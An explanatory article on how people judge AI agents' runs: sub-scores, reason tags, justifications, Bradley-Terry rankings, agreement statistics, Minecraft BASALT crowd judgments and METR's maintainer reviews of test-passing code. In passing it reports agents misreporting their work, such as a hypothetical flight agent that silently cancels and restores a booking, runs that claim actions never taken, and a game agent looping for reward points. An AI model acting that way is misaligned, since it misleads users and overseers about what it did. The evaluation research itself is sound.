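# Sub-scores and written reasons in human evaluation of AI agents

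## What a human judge can report about an agent's run

In human evaluation of AI agents, people examine what an agent did and record a judgment of it. Developers use these judgments to compare agents, find faults and train later versions. The judge usually records an overall verdict, which may be a pass or fail, a single score, or a choice between two attempts at the same task. Judges can also score separate qualities, point to the step where an attempt went wrong, and write down their reasons.

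AI agents "perceive and act on their environment with a degree of autonomy", according to the OECD's *Can we create a clear understanding of what agentic AI is and does?* Most current agents are language models that work through a task in many steps, using tools such as a web browser or an airline's booking system. A run is the full record of one attempt: the instruction, each action and its result, and the final message. Researchers also call it a trajectory, trace or transcript. Anthropic's *Demystifying evals for AI agents* distinguishes this record from the outcome, which is the state of the world when the run ends. For example, an agent may say it has booked a flight, but the outcome is whether the reservation exists in the airline's database.

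### What a success rate leaves out

Suppose a customer has two flights booked, one to Lisbon on Tuesday for work and one to Oslo in July for a family holiday, and asks an agent to move the Lisbon flight to Wednesday. At step 4 the agent cancels the Oslo booking. It rereads the account at step 6 and finds the mistake, buys back the same Oslo seats at the same price at step 7, and moves the Lisbon flight at step 9. Its closing message confirms the Lisbon change but doesn't mention Oslo. A program that checks the database afterwards finds both bookings correct and records a success. If someone else had bought the Oslo seats between steps 4 and 7, the family could have lost its holiday.

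A success rate averages such counts, so an agent that did this every time would score 100%, the same as one that never touched the wrong booking.

Published tests contain many runs of this sort. In *Beyond Task Completion*, Cao, Driouich and Thomas (2026) ran three language models as customer-service agents for a simulated airline and a simulated shop. They then used another language model, GPT-5, to search the successful runs for breaches such as breaking a company rule, misstating a policy or claiming an action that never took place. Between 27% and 78% of the successes contained a breach, though this range depends on how well GPT-5 interprets a policy. The ranking of the models changed once those runs no longer counted. In *Willful Disobedience* (2026), 48 of 58 runs with a perfect outcome score broke at least one procedural rule, but one common breach was to send the customer text and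 call a tool in the same message, which need not change the result. A large part of a human judge's job is to decide which breaches matter, since a count does not show this.

Agents with similar success rates can also have different weaknesses. The small web agents in *Where Did It Go Wrong?* (2026) all succeeded on 34–37% of tasks, but one was good at finding the right item and bad at the final action, while another searched too little. In *AgentLens* (2026), 54.9% of the failed coding runs had stayed close to a known good solution. *AgentLens* also calls a run that succeeds by a poor process a "lucky pass". The test for success can also be wrong. Anthropic describes a flight-booking test that its model Opus 4.5 "failed" by finding a loophole in the airline's policy, which gave the customer a better result than the expected answer.

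### Seven kinds of report

Metz, Lindner and colleagues (2024), in *Mapping out the Space of Human Feedback for Reinforcement Learning*, surveyed 141 papers and sorted the feedback people give agents along nine dimensions. They regard choosing between two outputs, the standard form of feedback in training language models, as very limited. Seven forms cover most of what evaluators collect when they judge finished runs.

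Suppose a judge reads the flight run (run A) alongside a second agent's attempt at the same task (run B). In run B, the agent goes straight to the Lisbon booking and never touches the Oslo one, but it takes 31 steps because it looks up the fare rules again before every action.

| Kind of report | What the judge might record |
|---|---|
| Overall verdict | Run A: pass. Or, between the two: B is better. |
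| Absolute sub-score | Run A, safety: 2 out of 5. |
| Single-criterion comparison | Safety: B is better. Efficiency: A is better. |
| Factual question | Did the agent cancel a booking that the customer wanted to keep? A yes, B no. |
| Reason tag | "Safer", ticked beside the vote for B. |
| Step annotation | Run A, step 4: cancels the wrong booking. |
| Justification | "B. The first one cancelled our holiday and never told us. It got the seats back, but that was luck." |

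The overall verdict is the only place where a judge weighs all parts of a run against each other. A judge who weighs both runs and prefers B has decided that one dangerous cancellation matters more than twenty-odd wasted steps, and the separate scores don't record that decision. But a vote for B with no scores or reasons attached could equally come from a judge who liked the wording of B's last message.

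An absolute sub-score rates a run on one criterion, such as safety, without comparing it to other runs. A judge can therefore give two bad runs a 2 each. The scale can be short. Annotators for *OSReward* (2026) rated each successful run 0, 0.5 or 1 on each of two criteria, alignment (how well the actions matched what the task intended) and efficiency. However, judges may use the scale differently, so one may give a 2 where another would give a 3.

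A single-criterion comparison avoids that problem, since the judge only has to say which run was safer. It also records when the run that lost overall was better at something, which an overall choice hides. Researchers favour comparisons because they assume that people find them easier than scores, according to *Reward Learning from Multiple Feedback Types* (2025), though this is only an assumption. Milani, Kanervisto and colleagues (2023) give a more practical reason in *BEDD*, a collection of human judgments of agents playing the video game Minecraft. A judge can usually tell which of two half-finished attempts is better, even when it is hard to know what score either deserves. However, comparisons don't show how good either run was, so B can be safer than A and still be unsafe. Kovuru and Jannu (2026) partly deal with this in *CoArena*, a design for a public site where users compare agents,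 by letting the judge declare both runs unacceptable.

Factual questions require the least interpretation. Two people who disagree about how much it matters that an agent cancelled and then restored a booking should still agree that it happened, and anyone can check their answer against the run. For example, on their form for a house-building task, Milani and colleagues ask whether the player harmed the village. But the form's designer has to think of the question beforehand, and a "yes" doesn't show how serious the harm was.

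A reason tag is a reason that the judge picks from a fixed list to explain a verdict. In *DSArena* (Sun, Huang and colleagues, 2026), people submit their own data, receive two analyses from unnamed agents and vote for one. They may then tick any of seven tags: more accurate, more complete, better report, better charts, better code, faster, or other. Voters ticked at least one tag in 1,751 of 2,038 comparisons, and chose "more complete" in 60.9% of those. Tags are quick to give and easy to count, but voters attach them only to the winner. Someone who votes for run B and ticks "safer" cannot also record that A was more efficient. An unticked box could mean that the runs tied on that quality, that the winner was worse on it, or that the voter didn't care about it.

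Step annotations show where a problem occurred. A developer can tell from a safety score of 2 that something is wrong with run A, and from the note at step 4 where to look. In *Latent Failure, Distant Repair* (2026), ten graduate students read runs of agents that operate a computer. For each failed run, they marked the step that caused the failure, the type of error, and the step at which the agent first recognised its own failure. On the flight run those steps would be 4 and 6, a delay of two. But the students marked causes only in failed runs, and the flight run passed, so they would not have marked step 4. In *OSReward*, annotators gave the extra scores only to successful runs, so failed runs lack them. The guidelines for *OSWorld-Pro* (2026) instead have people judge the goal, the subgoals, overall safety and each step of a run separately.

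The judge can also write a justification, which is free text explaining the verdict. In the table, the justification is the only entry that mentions the agent's silence about Oslo, because no box on the form covered it. Free text is the one place where a judge can bring up something the designers did not foresee, and the judge can also use it to add a condition or a degree ("it got the seats back, but that was luck"). However, someone has to read it all and decide how to count it, and people may not be able to report accurately what influenced their verdict. Milani and colleagues require at least 100 characters. *Counsel* (2026) uses the word "critique" for the equivalent text from an automatic judge, a language model that evaluates runs.

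Evaluators often combine these. On the Minecraft form, judges answer factual questions about a pair of videos, compare the two on single criteria, make an overall choice and give a justification.

### From pairwise verdicts to a ranking

A few thousand choices between pairs of runs do not yet say which agent is best, because the agents faced different opponents. The usual remedy is the Bradley–Terry model, which *Beyond Binary Verifiable Rewards* (2026) credits to a 1952 paper by Bradley and Terry. It assigns each agent a strength s and assumes that

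P(A beats B) = 1 / (1 + exp(−(sA − sB)))

Equal strengths give a probability of 0.5, and the probability approaches 1 as A's lead grows. Fitting the model means finding the strengths that make the recorded verdicts most probable. If an agent has no losses, raising its strength always improves the fit a little, so its estimated strength would grow without limit. Sun and colleagues prevent this by adding a small penalty on extreme values.

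On their leaderboard, Claude Opus 5 leads GPT-5.6 Sol by 133.1 points, on a scale where 400 points mean odds of 10 to 1. Converted back, sA − sB = 133.1 × ln(10) / 400 = 0.766, and the formula gives 1 / (1 + exp(−0.766)) = 0.68. Voters are therefore predicted to prefer Claude Opus 5 in about 68% of comparisons, or odds of 2.15 to 1. Sun and colleagues also refitted the statistical model to 500 random resamples of the votes. The 95% interval for the lead was 72.5 to 195.6 points, which corresponds to a predicted preference rate of 60% to 76%.

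The formula uses only the differences between agents' strengths. Adding the same amount to every strength changes nothing, so an agent can rank first even if every agent on the list is poor. The fitted strengths also don't show the reasons for the votes, unless someone fits the model again to part of the data. When Sun and colleagues did that, GPT-5.6 Sol came first among comparisons tagged "more accurate" and Claude Opus 5 came first among those tagged "more complete".

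*TrueSkill* (Herbrich, Minka and Graepel) describes a related system, built for online games, that stores an estimate of each competitor's skill and the uncertainty of that estimate. A newcomer's rating therefore changes a lot at first, then less as verdicts accumulate and the uncertainty shrinks.

### Agreement, reliability and validity

If two judges read the same run and reach different verdicts, at least one verdict depends on the judge as well as the run. Evaluators therefore have two judges read some of the runs and report agreement, which is how often the judges reach the same verdict.

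The raw percentage flatters the judges, because some matches happen by luck. Suppose two judges each pass 50 of the same 100 runs and fail the other 50, and their verdicts match on 80. Two people who tossed coins would both say "pass" on about 25 runs and both say "fail" on about 25, so chance alone yields 50% agreement. Cohen's kappa is the share of the remaining room that the judges filled:

kappa = (observed − chance) / (1 − chance) = (0.80 − 0.50) / (1 − 0.50) = 0.6

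A kappa of 1 means perfect agreement and 0 means no better than chance.

Correcting for chance agreement matters most when nearly all runs get the same verdict. In *Latent Failure, Distant Repair*, two annotators agreed on 98.6% of one agent's runs and 97.7% of another's, but kappa was lower for the first agent (0.86) than for the second (0.88). These figures imply chance agreement of about 90% for the first and 81% for the second. In *Benchmarking LLM Judges for Mobile Agent Evaluation* (2026), annotators agreed on 88.4% of success labels, and the final labels split almost evenly, with 492 successes and 439 failures. Chance agreement there should be close to 50%, which would make kappa about 0.77.

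Judgments of process seem harder to agree on than judgments of outcome. *The Art of Building Verifiers for Computer Use Agents* (2026) compares an automatic judge with human labels and finds lower agreement (kappa) on process than on outcome in all three of its settings. It attributes this to the greater subjectivity of process. That may be right, but the same gap would appear if the automatic judge were worse at assessing process than outcome.

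High agreement shows that a score is reliable, meaning that another judge would probably give the same one. It doesn't show that the score is valid, meaning that it measures what it is meant to measure. Suppose ten judges rate the flight run for safety but, short of time, read only the closing message. The message is polite and correct, so all ten give 5 out of 5. They agree perfectly, but their scores have nothing to do with safety. Judges who read every step can still make a subtler error, letting a good overall impression raise their ratings of separate qualities. Psychologists call this the halo effect.

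Agreement also depends on which runs the judges see. In *EVIDENT* (2026), three annotators reviewed 27 runs that an automatic judge had flagged as "hallucinated success", and all three confirmed the label on 25. This is good evidence that the flags were sound, but the annotators reviewed only flagged runs in that round, so we can't tell from it how many such runs the automatic judge missed.

Sun and colleagues' data give an example of why the name of a score matters. They picked out 37 pairs of analyses in which, according to three automatic judges, one report had better figures and the other was more correct. Human voters chose the more correct report in 40.5% of these pairs, while the automatic judges chose it in 68% to 78%. The human vote may be a perfectly valid measure of what users prefer, but relabelling it "quality of the statistics" would be a problem. However, the automatic judges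 themselves decided which report counted as correct, and voters indifferent to correctness might also have chosen that report in 15 of the 37 pairs.

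## Crowd judgments of game-playing agents

Video games were an early setting for collecting several kinds of report at once, because a crowd worker can watch two short videos and say which player did better. The fullest example is BEDD, a collection of Minecraft judgments that Milani and colleagues published in 2023. Its agents date from 2022 and are now only of historical interest, but people's written comments and ticked answers about them still show what a detailed form can add to an overall verdict.

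### Tasks without a reward function

Most game-playing agents of that period learned from a reward function, a formula that gives an agent points for what it does. Good formulas are hard to write, and Shah, Wang and colleagues (2022), in *Retrospective on the 2021 MineRL BASALT Competition on Learning from Human Feedback*, describe an agent in a boat-racing game that kept circling to collect bonus points and never finished the race. Shah, Wild and colleagues (2021), in *The MineRL BASALT Competition on Learning from Human Feedback*, therefore proposed a contest on tasks they expected to be hard to capture in such a formula. A paragraph of English describes each task, and people judge how well an agent carried it out.

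The contest ran in 2021 and again in 2022 with the same four tasks:

- **Cave.** Find a cave within three minutes, without digging down from the surface.
- **Waterfall.** Build a "beautiful waterfall" in the mountains, then take a "scenic picture" of it. Minecraft has no camera, so the picture is whatever the agent sees when it ends the episode.
- **Animal pen.** Fence in at least two animals of one kind beside a village house, with a gate, and without harming the village.
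- **House.** Build a new house in the style of the village within twelve minutes, again without harming the village, then turn around slowly to show it.

A program could check whether a pen has a gate. It would struggle to check whether a waterfall is beautiful.

In 2021, hired contractors watched pairs of videos and said which agent had done the task better. For a separate prize, the organisers had people compare the agents again on how human-like they were, and KAIROS, the overall winner, won that too. In their retrospective, Shah and colleagues thought a second round of judging might have reordered the top three teams. They also pointed out that human judges could describe how agents tend to fail, which a ranking leaves out.

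### The form and its cost

For the 2022 contest, the organisers recruited judges on Amazon Mechanical Turk, a website where people do small jobs for pay. Milani, Kanervisto and colleagues (2023) report in *Towards Solving Fuzzy Tasks with Human Feedback* that judges needed more than 10,000 accepted jobs and an acceptance rate above 99%, and had to pass a test of basic Minecraft knowledge. The judges compared 17 players: 13 contest entries, two human experts and two agents added by the organisers. One of the added agents was a baseline that had learned by copying recorded human play, and the other pressed buttons at random.

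Each judge saw a task description and two videos that began at the same spot in the same Minecraft world. The form started with factual questions, such as "Did this player create a waterfall?", which the judge could tick for either player or both. The judge then compared the players on single criteria, with "draw" and "N/A" as options. For the waterfall task, the criteria were who moved more efficiently, chose the better location, took the better picture and seemed more human-like. At the bottom of the page, the judge chose the better player overall, or a draw, and wrote a justification.

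Judges answered the specific questions first and were told that these "may help you decide" who did better, so their overall verdicts are not the ones they would have given unprompted. Someone who has just compared two locations will have location in mind when choosing a winner.

| Task | Comparisons | Answers per comparison | Average judging time | Draws | Positive justifications |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
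| Cave | 722 | 9 | 5.0 min | 28% | 80% |
| Waterfall | 682 | 7 | 4.9 min | 31% | 76% |
| Animal pen | 914 | 11 | 5.3 min | 44% | 57% |
| House | 731 | 9 | 6.3 min | 44% | 63% |

Sixty-five workers spent 273 hours on 3,049 comparisons. They gave 27,905 answers, including overall verdicts, and wrote 114,070 words of justification. The average comparison took 5.4 minutes and produced about 9 answers and 37 words of justification. Collection cost $14,849, or $4.87 per usable comparison.

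BEDD doesn't show how much of the judges' time went to the extra questions, because no group of judges gave only an overall verdict. The closest available test is to compare the waterfall and pen forms, since both tasks have a five-minute limit. The pen form has four more questions and took 24 seconds longer, or six seconds per extra question. But the videos show different things, and judges also wrote about three fewer words on the pen form. Milani and colleagues suggest that the extra pen questions had already covered much of what judges would otherwise have written. Measuring the added time properly would require giving a randomly chosen half of the judges a form with only the overall question.

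An agent has up to twelve minutes to build a house, but judges spent just over six minutes on the average house comparison. Unless most agents stopped early, some judges must have skipped or sped up parts of the videos.

The organisers checked the justifications for duplicated or irrelevant text to find careless workers, and removed 417 answers, 12% of the original total. Milani and colleagues recommend this method to other contests. It seems sensible, though bad writing is only indirect evidence of a bad vote, since a worker who pastes in the same sentence each time may still have watched the videos.

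Sub-scores and written justifications are most useful when judges call a draw. A draw can mean that two players were equally good, that both failed, or that each was better at something different, and only the sub-scores and the justification can distinguish these cases. Judges called a draw in 1,135 of the 3,049 comparisons (37%), down from 80% in 2021, although the switch from contractors to crowd workers may account for some of the change.

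### What the sub-scores showed

GoUp, the team that won in 2022, wrote scripts for the parts of each task that people could describe exactly and trained image-recognition models for the rest. On the waterfall task, its TrueSkill rating was 1.21, on a scale the organisers adjusted so that the 17 players averaged 0. The human experts scored 2.42 and 1.94, and the next-best entry scored 0.43. These ratings place GoUp clearly between the human experts and the other entries, but they don't show why.

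According to the sub-scores reported by Milani and colleagues, GoUp's agent created waterfalls at a rate close to that of the human players but did poorly on all the other criteria, including the choice of location and the quality of the picture. A test that checked only for a waterfall would have rated the agent nearly as high as the human players.

On the cave task, judges thought that the agent searched sensibly and reached areas where caves were likely, but it still had trouble finding them. Milani and colleagues infer that its cave detector was the weak point. This is plausible because GoUp used a separate detector, trained on 10,000 labelled images. A developer would know from the sub-scores to check the detector first. However, Milani and colleagues did not test their inference by replacing the detector to see whether the agent then found more caves.

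These profiles rest on fairly few judgments. Milani and colleagues report 394 comparisons in the subset they analysed, which covers six players. If those were spread evenly, each player appeared in about 33 comparisons per task, enough to reveal a large difference but not a small one.

GoUp's uneven scores across the criteria are some evidence that judges did not simply rate every criterion by their overall impression. The human experts' scores are less informative because no agent beat them on any criterion, which either better play or a halo effect could explain.

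Milani and colleagues propose checking such answers by including an agent that acts at random. It should do badly on nearly every question, so judges who rate it highly for its choice of location have either misunderstood the question or stopped paying attention. The exception is harm to the village, because an agent that achieves almost nothing may also damage almost nothing. For the same reason, a good score for harmlessness means little until we know that the agent did something. The check can't detect a halo effect, however, because a judge who sees that a player is hopeless and marks it down on everything without further thought will still pass.

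### Sentiment in the justifications

Milani and colleagues also used a program to label the tone of each free-text justification as positive, neutral or negative, and then compared the labels across players.

| Player | TrueSkill, average of four tasks | Positive justifications |
|---|---|---|
| Human expert 2 | 2.43 | 92% |
| Human expert 1 | 2.17 | 92% |
| GoUp | 0.73 | 74% |
| UniTeam (second place) | 0.13 | 66% |
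| Baseline | −0.32 | 65% |
| Random agent | −1.35 | 63% |

The percentages rank the players in the same order as TrueSkill, so tone carries some information about skill, but it distinguishes the players poorly. The baseline leads the random agent on TrueSkill by about as much as GoUp leads the baseline, and judges easily told the baseline and the random agent apart. Yet the two agents' shares of positive justifications differ by only two percentage points, and chance alone would often produce a gap that large (chi-square test, p = 0.74). After Milani and colleagues corrected for the number of tests, the only significant differences left were between a human expert and a machine.

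The published percentages are consistent with 337 justifications for the random agent and 411 for the baseline. With samples of that size, the true difference probably lies between about 5 points in the random agent's favour and 9 points in the baseline's. Even 9 points would be small for two players so far apart in skill, so small samples are not the main problem.

The more likely explanation is that each justification describes two players, but the program gives it one label, which counts for both. One judge, for example, credited the left player with finishing the whole task and complained that the other "did nothing and still behaved like a bot". When the random agent loses to a good opponent, praise for the opponent can therefore count as positive sentiment about the random agent.

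The figures by task are consistent with this. Judges' reasons were most positive for the cave task, followed by waterfall, house and pen, and draws became more common in the same order. When both agents fail, a judge has no winner to praise, which may explain the pattern, but four tasks are too few to prove it. Milani and colleagues also suggest that judges focus on successes when a task is easy.

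Tone is a small part of what the judges wrote. One judge of the waterfall task wrote that the left player "couldn't even manage to climb the side of a mountain", while the right player didn't finish the task but at least knew how to get around. A developer could act on either remark, but the sentiment label includes neither.

### Can judges tell a person from an agent?

Every BASALT form asked which player seemed more human-like. Milani and colleagues admit that the question is vague because it doesn't say whether the human is a beginner or an expert. Two other studies examined this criterion in a simpler setting, where a character only has to run across a game map to a target. Both used a form of Turing test, in which a judge tries to tell a person from a machine. *The Many Challenges of Human-Like Agents in Virtual Game Environments* (2025) describes the Turing test as the most common way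 to assess whether game characters are believable.

For *Navigation Turing Test (NTT)*, Devlin, Georgescu and colleagues (2021) recruited 60 judges from their institution's employees. Each judge watched ten pairs of videos, said which video was more likely to show a human, explained the choice and rated their certainty. Six pairs set a human player against an agent, and four set two agents against each other. The "symbolic" agent received only a few numbers, such as its position and the direction of the target, while the "hybrid" agent also received a coarse depth image of the scene. Unlike in BEDD, everyone in a group saw the same pairs, so differences between their answers came from the judges, not the videos.

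Judges picked out the human 84% of the time against the hybrid agent and 77% against the symbolic one. When the two agents were compared with each other, judges who had also been comparing humans with the hybrid agent chose the hybrid as more human-like 78% of the time, versus 62% for judges who had been comparing humans with the symbolic agent. Devlin and colleagues had matched the videos across the two groups, and they suspect that exposure to one agent changed how judges saw the other. This would mean that a rating of human-likeness depends partly on what else the judge has just watched.

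They also trained six automatic classifiers to distinguish human recordings from agent recordings. The best two agreed with the majority of judges on 85% of the human–agent pairs. The majority had correctly identified the human in every one of those pairs, so a classifier could match the judges just by identifying the human, without otherwise imitating their judgment. All six classifiers did poorly on pairs of agents.

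Milani, Juliani and colleagues (2023) repeated the test in *Navigates Like Me* with crowd workers and a third agent. The researchers had watched the older agents and noticed three faults: sudden camera swings, collisions with walls, and slow movement. To make the third agent, they added a penalty for each fault to the hybrid agent's reward function and let it turn by finer angles. Each judge compared six pairs of videos, and each pair showed a human and one of the agents.

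| Agent | Judges | Median accuracy | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| Symbolic | 50 | 0.83 | 0.67 to 1.00 |
| Hybrid | 50 | 0.83 | 0.83 to 1.00 |
| New agent | 92 | 0.50 | 0.50 to 0.50 |

Under their rule, an agent passes if the interval includes 0.50, the accuracy of guessing. This can make passing easier in a small study, because fewer judges give a wider interval. Milani and colleagues therefore redid the calculation 100 times with 50 of the 92 judges, and the agent passed every time. A greater limitation is that all 92 judges saw the same six pairs, so the result is firm for those videos but less so for the agent in general.

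The judges' certainty was a poor guide to their accuracy. On a scale from 1 (extremely certain) to 5 (extremely uncertain), the median was 2.17 for both the new agent and the symbolic agent, though judges were far more accurate about the symbolic agent.

### The cues that judges named

The votes show that the new agent could pass for a person. To find out what judges looked for, Milani and colleagues took up to three explanations from each judge in the hybrid and new-agent studies. They coded 395 of them by theme, noting whether the judge saw more or less of each quality. Two annotators divided the coding, with an average kappa of 0.78 on the 99 explanations they both coded.

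Judges mentioned smoothness of movement most often. It accounted for about 40% of the codes for behaviour they considered human-like and about 49% for behaviour they did not. Judges also often mentioned whether the character seemed to be heading for a goal and whether it responded to its surroundings, for example by keeping to a path or picking up useful items. Some mentioned collisions, and others compared the character's play with their own or cited only a feeling.

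How judges interpreted a feature mattered as much as which feature they mentioned. Judges who identified the human in more than 80% of their pairs mentioned smoothness about as often as the others, but they more often took smooth movement as a sign of a human. The less accurate judges more often took it as a sign of a machine, apparently because they expected a machine to move perfectly. Tagging both reasons as "smoothness" would have hidden this disagreement.

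Most of the less accurate judges must have come from the study of the new agent, which its designers built to move smoothly, so the more and less accurate judges were largely watching different agents. This is less worrying because Milani and colleagues found no difference in the mix of codes between the two agents. That finding also means that judges who could not tell agent from human gave much the same kinds of reasons as judges who could. Their explanations may describe their general beliefs about people and machines rather than a difference they spotted in the videos.

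The written reasons also revealed an ambiguity in the question that the votes alone would not have shown. The form asked which video "navigates more like a human would in the real world". One judge took this literally and objected that such a jump would badly hurt a real person. Another accepted a bump into a wall as human, because players do that "when they get distracted and look away for a moment". Annotators checked 53 explanations to see how the judges had read the question, and found that 11 were about people playing video games, 2 were about people in the real world, and 40 were unclear. Milani and colleagues suspect that their earlier questions about gaming experience had pushed judges towards the video-game reading.

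### Later work with newer agents

Other researchers seem to have made little use of BEDD's judgments. The University of Bath's page for the paper by Milani and colleagues lists three citations. *Incremental Hierarchical Tucker Decomposition* (2024) used the BASALT recordings of human play, but only to test data compression.

*Self-Improving Video-to-Action Models* (2026) reused the tasks and the 2022 starting points with a newer agent, but replaced the human judges with fixed rules. A waterfall counts as a success if the agent places the water and has the waterfall in view when the episode ends. The rule treats all agents alike, as intended. But it leaves out the words "beautiful" and "scenic" from the task, so it doesn't score the choice of location or much of the picture quality on which judges had marked GoUp down.

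*MineExplorer* (2026) used human ratings to check its rule-based scoring. Annotators watched Claude Opus 4.6, a language model from Anthropic, play Minecraft and rated how well it completed each task on a five-point scale. The average rating was close to 4 when a program detected every milestone in the task, and below 3 when it detected none. *MineExplorer* concludes that the milestones are a reliable substitute for human judgment. The ratings support this conclusion for telling complete success from complete failure, but a single overall rating can't show whether the annotators and the program detected the same faults.

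Later studies have followed the test of human-likeness more closely. In *Learning Human-Like RL Agents Through Trajectory Optimization With Action Quantization* (2025), each evaluator answered about 17 questions, choosing the more human-like of two videos each time. Real people won 74% of their comparisons, the best agent 71% and the weakest 14%. Evaluators could give reasons only at the end, when they saw one video from the players they had found most human-like and one from those they had found least human-like. This greatly reduces the writing required, but it produces only a general impression of the two extremes and no reason for any particular vote.

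*Exploring Collaboration between a language and a non-language agent* (2026) sets out a chess study in which participants say which player they believe is the AI, then rate from 1 to 5 how human their opponent seemed and how much they enjoyed the game. Because enjoyment has its own scale, participants can report enjoying a game against an opponent that didn't seem human. In the study's design, the human-likeness ratings serve as extra evidence alongside the guesses. However, people who have just named their opponent as the AI will probably hesitate to rate it as human. Asking half of the participants for the ratings first would show how much the first answer influences the second.

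## Expert reviews of agents' professional work

Researchers hire people from the relevant profession to evaluate agents' professional work, because few others can tell, for example, whether a change to a statistics library will cause trouble later. In the studies below, these experts saw only the finished product, such as a code change or a slide deck, so they could record how far it was from usable and what was wrong with it, but not the step at which the run went wrong.

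### Code that passed the tests

The most detailed example is *Many SWE-bench-Passing PRs Would Not Be Merged into Main* (2026) by METR, a nonprofit that assesses the capabilities and risks of AI. The study is about SWE-bench Verified, a benchmark of 500 real problems from open-source software projects. For each problem, an agent writes a change to the project's code, and an automated grader runs tests on it. In a real project, a maintainer (someone responsible for the code) would also read the change before merging it into the project's main version.

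METR recruited two active maintainers from scikit-learn and one each from Sphinx and pytest, three of the benchmark's twelve projects. They reviewed 296 changes written by agents running on five language models. Of these, 265 had passed the tests. The other 31 had failed, and METR used them to check whether the tests were rejecting good work, which happened on only one of 27 problems. The maintainers also reviewed 47 human-written changes that the projects had already merged. METR did not tell the maintainers who had written each change, though they may have guessed some from the style.

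The review form had seven fields:

| What the maintainer recorded | What METR did with it |
|---|---|
| Decision: accept or request changes | Main result |
| Main reason for a rejection: core functionality, damage to other code, or code quality | Breakdown by model |
| Progress towards a mergeable change, 0 to 100% | Second measure of success |
| Time spent on the review | No published result |
| Time the maintainer would need to write the change from scratch | No published result |
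| Confidence in the decision, 1 to 10 | No published result |
| Free-text feedback | Four reviews printed as examples |

Each change had only one reviewer, so METR could not measure agreement between maintainers. Instead, it used the 47 human changes, all of which the projects had merged. METR's maintainers accepted only 68% of them. METR divides each agent's acceptance rate by this baseline, so an agent with an acceptance rate of 34% gets an adjusted score of 50%. The test scores need no adjustment because every human change passes the tests.

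This adjustment is reasonable but rough. It assumes that maintainers wrongly reject good agent changes as often as good human ones. If some maintainers approved a human change because they recognised it as already in their project, 68% is too high and the agents' adjusted scores are too low. The sample of 47 human changes is also small, so the 95% interval for the human rate runs from about 54% to 80%. Across that range, the adjusted score of the agent in the example would vary from 43% to 63%. METR's error margins don't include this uncertainty.

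After the adjustment, the agents' acceptance rate averaged 24.2 percentage points below their test score (standard error 2.7), compared with 34.9 points without it. An unlucky sample of human changes can't explain the gap, which would vanish only if maintainers accepted about 37% of human changes, far below the interval above. The gap appeared in all three projects, ranging from 18.3 points for scikit-learn to 43.1 for pytest. But Sphinx and pytest each had only one reviewer, so the differences between projects may be due to the reviewers.

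METR also tested whether the gap is growing. It fitted a line through the five models' scores by release date and found that acceptance rose 9.6 points a year more slowly than test scores. METR calls this trend only suggestive. The difference has a standard error of 5.5 points, so it is not significant at the usual 5% level. When METR kept only the models that were the best available at their release, which meant dropping GPT-5, the difference fell to 4.1 points with a standard error of 12.1. For scikit-learn alone, acceptance rose faster than test scores.

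### What progress scores and rejection reasons added

A maintainer may request changes as small as renaming a variable or as large as rethinking the whole approach. The decision is the same in both cases, but the progress score distinguishes them. Human-written changes averaged about 90% progress. About 85% of them scored at least 80%, but maintainers accepted only 68%, so about one in six scored that high without being accepted.

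METR's averages allow a rough version of the same calculation for the agents. They made about 475 attempts (five models on 95 problems), and 56% passed the tests. The unadjusted gap between tests and maintainers is 34.9 points if success means acceptance, but 23.8 if it means at least 80% progress. That leaves 21% of attempts accepted and 32% rated at 80% or more. As shares of the changes that passed the tests, and assuming that every accepted change scored at least 80%, this gives:

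| Maintainer's judgment | Agent changes that passed the tests | Human changes |
|---|---|---|
| Accepted | 37% | 68% |
| Rejected, progress at least 80% | 20% | 17% |
| Rejected, progress below 80% | 43% | 15% |

Near misses were about equally common in both groups. Almost all of the difference comes from changes that maintainers thought were further from finished, so fussiness about small flaws doesn't explain why they rejected so much agent code. A percentage is hard to interpret, because a change at 60% might need ten more minutes or another afternoon. METR also asked how long the maintainer would take to write the whole change, and multiplying that time by the missing share would give a crude estimate of the work left.

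The rejection reasons showed that models with similar test scores had different faults. GPT-5 passed the tests on 61 problems and Claude Sonnet 4.5 on 63, but maintainers found GPT-5's code quality much worse. METR also used the reasons to compare successive Anthropic models. The share of acceptable changes barely rose from Claude 3.7 Sonnet to Claude 4 Opus, but the reasons revealed progress, since many attempts that would once have failed the tests now had nothing worse than poor code quality. From Claude 3.5 Sonnet to 3.7 Sonnet, many more changes were acceptable, but more of the changes that passed the tests failed to fix the problem properly.

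These reasons are coarse. Each rejection has one main reason, so a change with a bug and bad style counts only once, and some rejections have no recorded reason. "Code quality" covers both needlessly long code and code that ignores a project's conventions, which a developer would fix in different ways. The maintainers' written feedback probably distinguishes the two, but METR did not categorize it. METR also did not use the confidence ratings. If the maintainers were unsure about most of the human changes they rejected, that would support METR's decision to treat those rejections as noise.

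The 24.2-point gap comes from a test in which each agent had one attempt and no feedback, whereas a human contributor usually revises a change after review. METR thinks better prompting could fix many of the quality problems and does not claim the agents were incapable of acceptable work. The tasks were old, and the maintainers reviewed the changes without the automatic checks that normally run alongside a review. METR also told them to ignore missing tests, which favoured the agents. The models date from 2024 and 2025, and much stronger ones have replaced them, so today's gap may be very different.

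METR had tried a smaller version of this in its *Research Update* (2025). Its own staff, not maintainers, reviewed one agent's code on 18 tasks, with one run per task. The tasks were much larger, with human solutions that changed over 500 lines on average, compared with about 17 in the later study. The agent's code often passed every test but "very rarely passed manual review", according to METR's *June–August 2025 progress report* (2025).

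The earlier reviewers checked each change for five kinds of fault: wrong or missing functionality, too few tests, poor documentation, formatting problems, and other code quality problems. This list shows a developer when formatting is the only fault, in which case an automatic formatter might make the change acceptable. If the form recorded only formatting as the main reason, the developer couldn't tell whether the documentation was poor too.

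### Review comments turned into tests

Maintainers routinely write comments like these when reviewing each other's code. In *SWE-Gate*, He, Wang and colleagues (2026) used such comments to build a benchmark to measure how often an agent fixes a bug but breaks a requirement that a reviewer would add.

In one of their tasks, a data-processing function silently accepts data types it can't handle, and the agent has to make it raise an error. They add a requirement, which they call a constraint, that the error message must name the unsupported type. One test checks that the function raises an error, and another checks the message. An agent that writes "unsupported type" without naming the type passes the first test but fails the second.

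To build the tasks, He and colleagues collected review comments from mature Python projects and had a language model extract the explicit requests. They discarded requests that a program could not check and those about formatting, naming or documentation. An agent then planted a matching bug in another project and wrote the two tests and two sample repairs, one that passed only the test for the bug and one that passed both tests. The samples show that a repair can fix the bug without meeting the constraint, and that an agent can do both. People inspected every task that passed the automatic checks, which left 303 tasks in 75 projects.

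| Model | Repairs that fixed the bug | Of these, broke the constraint |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | 227 | 67 (30%) |
| GPT-5.4-mini | 187 | 67 (36%) |
| DeepSeek-V4-Flash | 202 | 72 (36%) |
| GPT-4o-mini | 28 | 15 (54%) |
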